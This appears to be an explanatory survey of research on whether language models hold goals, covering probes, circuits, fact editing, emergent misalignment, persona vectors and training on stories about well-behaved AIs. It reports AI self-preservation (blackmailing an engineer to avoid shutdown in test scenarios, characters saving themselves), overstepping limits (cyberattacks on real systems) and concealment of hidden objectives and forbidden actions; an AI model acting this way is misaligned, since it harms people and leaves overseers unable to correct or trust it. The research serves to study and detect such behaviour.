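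The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the test sets. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers corrected for a bias toward one answer. For GPT-J, the only one of the six trained purely to predict the next token, the probe was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the model's corrected answers and 50% for guessing.

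About half of the probe's advantage over the raw answers could therefore be obtained without looking inside the network. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) raises the same issue about later claims that models know more than they show. If half the questions in a test have the answer "yes" and half "no", a model that always answers "yes" is right only half the time, but it may still give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" is correct. Anyone who can read the output probabilities could discover that.

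Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on it stayed above 82%. UnifiedQA seemed to imitate the mistakes while representing the right answers, as some people suspected GPT-3 of doing. However, prompts that started with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done badly because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers did not test the method on models that were lying.

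The formula also doesn't refer to truth, so any property that belongs to exactly one of the two versions will satisfy it, such as being the one a particular character would agree with. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most obvious difference between the versions and assumes that the next most obvious difference is knowledge, but it may be something else. With a model that can write as anyone, the probe might find what the current speaker believes instead of what the model treats as true in every context.

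### Circuits small enough to trace

Probes and edits show that information is present and has effects, but not how the network computes it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied that computation in attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They discovered induction heads, but did not analyze larger models in that paper.

A year later, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained one behavior of GPT-2 small, a real language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced what one head passed on with what it had computed for a sentence with unrelated names, then checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They found that the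 process works roughly as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others use this to direct attention away from "John".
3. A third group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads. GPT-2 typically makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. When the heads outside the circuit are fixed at their average values, the ratio is about 22, which is 87% of the original on the logarithmic scale the researchers used.

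The explanation also predicted that a second mention of Mary would cause a new mistake, because the circuit relies on repetition. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead did not increase the errors.

Even so, the circuit was incomplete. When the researchers disabled all the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. They traced only attention heads, although GPT-2 also needs the feed-forward layers between them to do the task.

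"Interpretability in the Wild" (2022) gave the most detailed explanation at the time of how a language model performs a natural-language task. It covered a three-step rule for choosing which of two names completes a sentence. The answer is already in the prompt, and the model, GPT-2 small, is about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3. When the attention heads that normally copy the name to the output were disabled, backup heads took over much of their role. This suggests a difficulty for anyone looking for an optimizer, since disabling the part that seems responsible for a behavior may not stop it.

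### Changing a single fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied how language models recall facts, using GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then added random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model usually stopped giving the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one point in the network.

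Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle layer's activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which the researchers suspected of working like a lookup table, in which a weight matrix W takes a key k that stands for the subject and returns a value Wk that carries facts about it.

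If that is right, a small change to W should replace one fact. To make the key k* return a new value v*, the simplest change is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*·k*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, and multiplying it by any key at right angles to k* gives the same value as before. The researchers' actual formula also accounts for overlap among ordinary keys.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) used a method for editing a model's weights to insert thousands of false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96% of cases when the prompt was reworded. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. For similar subjects that the edit was not meant to affect, the true answer was still more probable than the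 false one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit.

Researchers could find and change something like a belief in a base model, but it was not much like an agent's belief. Someone who learned that the Space Needle was in Paris would stop naming it as a landmark in Seattle. In GPT-2 XL, "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" have to be edited separately. *Searching for Search* also mentions early evidence that such edits do not reliably carry over to their logical consequences.

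### What inner search might look like

None of these studies looked for an inner optimizer. NicholasKees and janus, who had been working at the AI safety company Conjecture, considered how to look for one and reported mainly that they were confused. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defined an optimizer by its internal search, but the two thought nobody understood search clearly enough to recognize it in a network.

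Familiar search programs generate candidates, score them and improve on the best. People often narrow the options first. A chess player looks for threats, which any good plan has to deal with, and someone planning a long trip knows before choosing a destination that it will probably involve a flight. If one requirement rules out three quarters of 1,024 possible plans, applying it leaves 256 without the searcher examining any plan individually. A researcher who expected to find a list of scored plans in the network would miss this kind of search.

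The transformer architecture also limits how a model can search. GPT-3's layers do not share weights, so a search that scores options at ten different layers would need ten separately learned copies of the scoring procedure. That makes long, repetitive searches unlikely within one prediction. A network might instead form an answer in its early layers and refine it in later ones.

The post suggests looking for an input that specifies the goal, perhaps stored separately, because a general search procedure must work for many goals. If researchers found such an input, they could change it and check whether the same procedure found solutions to a different problem. That would also answer much of Steven Byrnes and John Maxwell's question about how general a predictor's planning was.

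NicholasKees and janus warned that experiments usually test something narrower than the idea behind them. If a linear probe finds no candidate plans, the network may still represent some in another form. Nobody yet knew that the first Othello probes had just failed in this way.

### The state of the evidence at the end of 2022

By the end of 2022, there was good evidence that training on text can produce internal models of a situation and that networks use them. There was no evidence that a base model had a goal that stayed the same across prompts, but researchers had hardly looked for one, and their methods would probably have missed it.

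Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that a model had such a goal, and that the available methods would find it 5% of the time if it existed. Finding nothing would lower that estimate only to about 9.5%. If the methods would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 1%. The tools of 2022 were much closer to the first case, especially for models as large as GPT-3.

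Behavioral tests work on models of any size, but they can't distinguish a goal from a habit. They can also mislead researchers about base models if the model tested has had further training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that models tuned on human ratings tend to agree with users at the expense of the truth, partly because raters prefer agreeable answers. This tendency appears under many prompts, unlike GPT-3's opinions of science in Amanda Askell's examples. But it is evidence about the effects of tuning, and it may be only a habit of agreeing rather than a goal.

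### What later methods can detect

The tools have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's 2025 rhyme study found and changed a planned word in a model that people used. But progress on understanding search in general has been slower. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found look-ahead in a chess network but wrote that they did not know much about how the network carries it out. A group that grew out of the work at Conjecture began *Understanding Search in Transformers*, a project that trains toy networks on spatial tasks.

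In 2024 Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues fully traced how one small transformer finds a path through a tree. The model starts at the goal and works backward, about one step per layer, so it never has to compare possible routes. Researchers looking only for scored candidate routes would have missed this method.

*searching for searching for search*, a February 2024 reply to the 2022 post, concludes that the concept of search may be too confused for this research to be worth pursuing. *Position* (2025) proposes a research program to identify the algorithms that language models run, which suggests that much about them was still unknown. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task as a test case.

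Researchers have made more progress on detecting goals and hidden behavior, at least when researchers have put them there. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), probes are now among the most widely used tools in the field, and one use is to detect behavior that a model has not yet shown. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that the company had trained to misbehave when a certain cue appeared. They could predict almost perfectly when the models would misbehave, using a linear probe based on little more than "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous.

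Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the closest to a direct test. The researchers trained a model to do things it had learned automated raters liked, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using internal features, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could use only the model's outputs, failed.

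This shows that researchers can sometimes find an objective that persists across many prompts. But the model was a tuned assistant, and its makers had given it the objective on purpose. A goal that arose by accident in a base model could be weaker or take a form nobody thought to check for. Researchers also learned more from the model when they had it write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's, which suggests that the concealment was partly specific to the assistant character.

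<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: Perez et al. (December 2022) is in this section's remit but is left out, because the researcher's notes say the source was marked not to be used; behavioral results for base models are therefore thin. The pages did not include MacDiarmid et al. (2024), Brinkmann et al. (2024) or Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives (2025), and gave only excerpts of Elhage et al. and the 2023 Othello follow-up; details of these come from background knowledge and need checking against the originals. An earlier section says that after the beaker edit the model "never wrote an instruction to pour it out"; the original paper reports only 58% (BART) and 75% (T5) consistent continuations, so that sentence should be corrected. -->

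## Does a goal belong to the model, the character or the whole system?

The model in Anthropic's auditing experiment revealed more about what it was hiding when it wrote the user's lines than when it wrote the assistant's. Its concealment therefore belonged partly to a character, although the same weights produced both speakers. Much of the argument between 2020 and 2022 was about cases like this. People who agreed on exactly what text GPT-3 would write could still disagree about whether a goal in that text belonged to the network, the speaker or the whole program.

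### A dishonest car dealer

In a hypothetical case, someone gives a base model a prompt that describes a used-car dealer who cheats his customers and includes some of his emails. The model writes more of them, and a script sends each one to a real buyer. In a second version, the script also adds the buyers' replies to the prompt before the model writes again.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model playing a similar dealer. The dealer has to lie about a car's age to cheat a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to cheat another who knows only its age.

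### What best predicts the emails

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as having a goal when doing so is useful for predicting its behavior, an approach he called the intentional stance. Suppose that each email contains one lie and that the two kinds of buyer are equally common. If we assume the dealer wants as much money as possible, we expect him to lie about whatever the buyer can't check. If 90% of the emails match this expectation, a forecast that gives the expected lie a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The rule "he always lies about the age" does no better than guessing.

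*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this idea into a measure, by which a system is more goal-directed the more accurately we can predict its behavior by assuming that it pursues some goal.

By this standard, the dealer has a goal for as long as his text lasts, and so does the program that sends his emails. The network meets the standard much less well because it changes characters, like the chameleon in Chalmers's comparison. It may be writing as an honest mechanic for the next user, and assuming that the network is greedy won't help predict the mechanic's emails.

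### What the network computes

Hubinger and colleagues define an inner optimizer as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective. The emails alone can't show whether the network ran such a search. It might have compared several lies by how much money each would bring in, or it might have learned from reports of fraud which lies fraudsters tell which buyers.

Even if researchers found such a search, its objective would come from the prompt. The network would do the searching, but for the dealer's purposes, and it would search for something else under another prompt. The dealer has no mechanism of his own for searching. The script doesn't search either, although a programmer could add a tree search like the one in Leo Gao's design.

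### What would change the emails

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world differently. This is close to the definition used here.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability

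0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

while stepping left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change will step left.

A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. In it, getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse lands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

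A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count most systems trained by reinforcement learning together with their training process, because the finished policy no longer adapts but training would have produced a different policy in a different world.

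Suppose buyers start checking mileage online, so lying about it only drives them away. If the script just sends emails, the model keeps producing the same lies, like the thermostat. If the script also adds the buyers' replies to the next prompt, a model that continues the text well will have the dealer try something else after a complaint about the mileage. The whole system then adapts, like other agents built from a model and a wrapper.

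In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a related method to infer what a language model's output is meant to achieve. Roughly, someone acts to bring about an outcome if they would have no reason to act that way once the outcome was guaranteed. In the dealer's case, we could add a message saying that the buyer has already paid in full and can't get the money back. If the lies stop, they were probably meant to get the money, but if they continue, the model may just be copying the style of the earlier emails.

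The answers for the dealer case are as follows:

| | Network alone | Dealer in the text | Model, script and buyers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does assuming a goal help predict behavior? | Not across prompts | Yes, while the text lasts | Yes |
| Does it search for the best lie? | Unknown | Not by any means of his own | Only if the network does |
| Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | No | Only if the text reports the change | Yes, if the model continues the text well |

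The first and third rows conflict most clearly when the script only sends emails. A police officer could predict those emails very well by assuming greed, but the script would keep sending them unchanged long after they stopped bringing in money.

### Where to draw the boundary

The causal answer also depends on how much of the system we include. If the money stopped, the person running the script would rewrite the prompt, so the script and its operator together adapt even without the buyers' answers. The training text includes lies that real swindlers chose because they worked, and if other lies had worked better, the model would have learned to write those. Its skill at lying therefore comes partly from other people's goals.

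In the LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one of the paper's authors similarly noted that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without being remade. The dealer who receives answers is at least closer to a proper agent than the one who doesn't.

A commenter there objected that the method can't start until someone decides what counts as a policy. This choice matters for language models because the policy could be either the network's fixed rule from text to next token or the dealer's way of handling buyers. On the first reading, a buyer's complaint is only a new input and nothing has adapted. On the second, the policy changed after the complaint. Kenton and colleagues accept that their classification depends on which variables the modeler includes.

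*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, takes the broader view. It lists the characters of language models as goal-directed agents, along with bacteria, football teams and governments, and counts learning from a prompt as a form of adaptation. It also treats agency as a matter of degree that varies along several dimensions, such as how many options a system has, how much influence it has, and how consistently it pursues a goal. On this view, the dealer is an agent, though it has few options and exists only briefly.

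### Role play without an actor

Shanahan and colleagues attribute every apparent goal to the character. Building on janus's *Simulators*, they describe the base model and sampling loop together as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions", and no true voice that a clever prompt could bring out.

They prefer to compare the model to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part, because the model doesn't settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with a game in which a chatbot thinks of an object and a person tries to guess it by asking questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Someone who had chosen an object at the start would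 name the same one every time.

The argument shows that the chatbot hadn't chosen an object, but a network that hasn't done so can still have a lasting aim of another kind. Shanahan and colleagues offer no experiment that rules this out. Their view of the simulator rests mainly on how base models work and are trained, so it has the same gaps as the argument from myopic training.

Their account is more useful for distinguishing kinds of false statements. If a model is making something up, its answers will vary widely across repeated samples. If it is playing an honest speaker with outdated information, such as one who thinks France are still football's world champions after Argentina's win in 2022, the samples will mostly agree. A deceptive character such as the dealer may also answer consistently within one conversation, but he has to tell different people different things, so an investigator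 could detect the deception by posing as each buyer in a separate conversation.

### Whether the difference matters in practice

The buyers lose the same amount of money whether the goal belongs to the model, the character or the whole system. In *Do As Do Does, Part Deux*, the philosopher John Holbo (2023) sums up the general principle as "do is as do does". He argues that something that can trick people is a trickster, just as something that can mimic a chess master is a chess master. If an AI killed everyone by mindlessly imitating a hostile AI, he writes, the mindlessness would make the outcome more ironic but no less harmful. Shanahan and colleagues agree that a fraud victim would take little comfort in knowing the model was only playing a role, and say that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a model can send email.

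Holbo accepts the principle as a moral judgment but doubts that it helps us predict what will happen next. If something makes small plans that succeed and is quickly getting smarter, we can expect it to make big plans. But something that only seems to make small plans won't necessarily soon seem to make big ones, just as even a lifelike painting of a clever child doesn't turn into a painting of a clever adult.

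A commenter replied that a language model is more like a painter than a painting, and that such painters had been improving rapidly. Holbo answered that a better image generator, given the same request, should paint a better picture of the same child. Likewise, a better predictor would write more convincing emails for the dealer, a second-rate swindler, without making him a first-rate one. That is a good reason not to infer greater ambition from greater skill, but it offers little protection if someone changes the prompt to describe a brilliant swindler or trains the model on which emails bring in money.

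Another commenter argued that a language model couldn't carry out a long plan on its own because its text would eventually turn into nonsense, and people wouldn't correct it if the plan was to conquer them. The commenter added that larger models stay coherent for longer. The limit therefore applies to particular models, and it has weakened since 2023.

Where the goal is located matters more when someone wants to stop the fraud. If the goal belongs to the character, deleting the prompt removes it, and the same model can safely write recipes for someone else. If the goal is in the weights, a new prompt may only hide it, and every other user of the model has reason to worry. The dealer can also act only through his text and the script. He can't withdraw money from a bank account if nothing carries out his instructions, however cunning they are.

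MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent that doesn't persist can't coherently pursue a goal. But Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a threatened chatbot character might try to save the servers it runs on, the program behind all its conversations, or a record of one conversation that someone could restart later. Saving the record is the easiest because it requires only copying text, and users did this for their chatbot personas in 2025. A character can therefore continue after its conversation ends if someone saves the text and uses it again.

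### How a character could become a lasting disposition

Fine-tuning can make one character the default. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the helpful AI assistant began as a poorly specified character. Developers prompted base models to continue dialogues with a kind of assistant that had never existed, so the training text contained little about how it would think or feel. The models had to fill this gap with whatever else they had learned about AI, including science fiction and warnings about dangerous systems.

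Evan Hubinger agreed with most of *the void* but doubted that discussing future alignment problems had a substantial effect. Another reader replied that many different characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout fine-tuning, and that text from before fine-tuning could influence which of them the model ended up with. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) pointed out that people also speak as different characters, for example when they improvise on stage. But a person's characters share one body and its needs, and nobody has shown that a base model has anything comparable.

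In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence that a small amount of training can change the default character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should rule over people. It did this about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

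The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally bad, so the model must have learned something from the context in which the assistant wrote it. One explanation treats the model's predictions as a sum over possible authors. A malicious author is more likely than a helpful one to insert flaws secretly, so training may have raised the probability of a malicious author in every context, not just in programming.

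*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. The internal activity that a question produced in the pretrained model helped predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. This suggests the misalignment depends partly on what the network had already learned from predicting text.

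### Measuring and moving a character trait

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a way to measure such changes inside the network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Starting from a description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, researchers collect the network's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The vector is the difference between the averages:

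v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it).

While the network writes, they replace its activity h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. They can also measure how far h already points in the direction of v, which may reveal a change of character before it shows in the text.

The Llama experiment used a similar vector for honesty, taken from the model before its harmful fine-tuning. That fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding the vector by one method raised the score to 79.4% and reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%. Since the vector still worked in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning had apparently left the model's representation of honesty in place and changed how the model used it. But 24.2% of answers were still misaligned, which shows that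 the bad character involved more than dishonesty.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to improve a character by changing what the model expected of AIs in general. Older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional workplace scenarios. In one, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, hadn't prepared it for such situations, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in a story might. Misconduct was common when the AI in the scenario was called Claude and more common when it had another name.

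Researchers trained a base model on invented documents, then gave it some ordinary chat training. The documents included descriptions of Claude's intended character and stories in which AIs behaved well. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. A LessWrong reader had made a similar proposal in 2022, to fill the internet with stories about friendly AI.

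Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in scenarios nearly identical to the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test mainly improved the test score.

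After training on the documents, the models still answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were not fully attached to the Claude persona.

Misconduct also continued outside the tests. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. He added that Anthropic increasingly needed to look inside its models to understand such behavior and to anticipate how training would shape later models. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who had measured success on a limited set of tests and warned that other situations might still produce misconduct. Training can apparently make one character much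 more likely while leaving others possible.

All these experiments tested fine-tuned models, so they provide only indirect evidence about the claims people made about GPT-3 in 2020. They show that a trait can spread from one context to many once further training favors it, but not that next-token training on ordinary text gives a network a settled character. The story experiment comes closest to testing this, because its documents resembled ordinary training text. A more direct test would give the base model the blackmail scenario before and after training on the stories, with no chat training in between.

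<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the pages did not include Betley et al. (2025), the persona vectors paper or the full text of "the void", and gave only an excerpt of Ward et al.; the rates, the security-class control, the essay's main argument and the account of intention come from background knowledge and need checking against the originals. Lindsey's remark that character shaping often holds only in narrow contexts is left out, because the supplied page breaks off before it. -->
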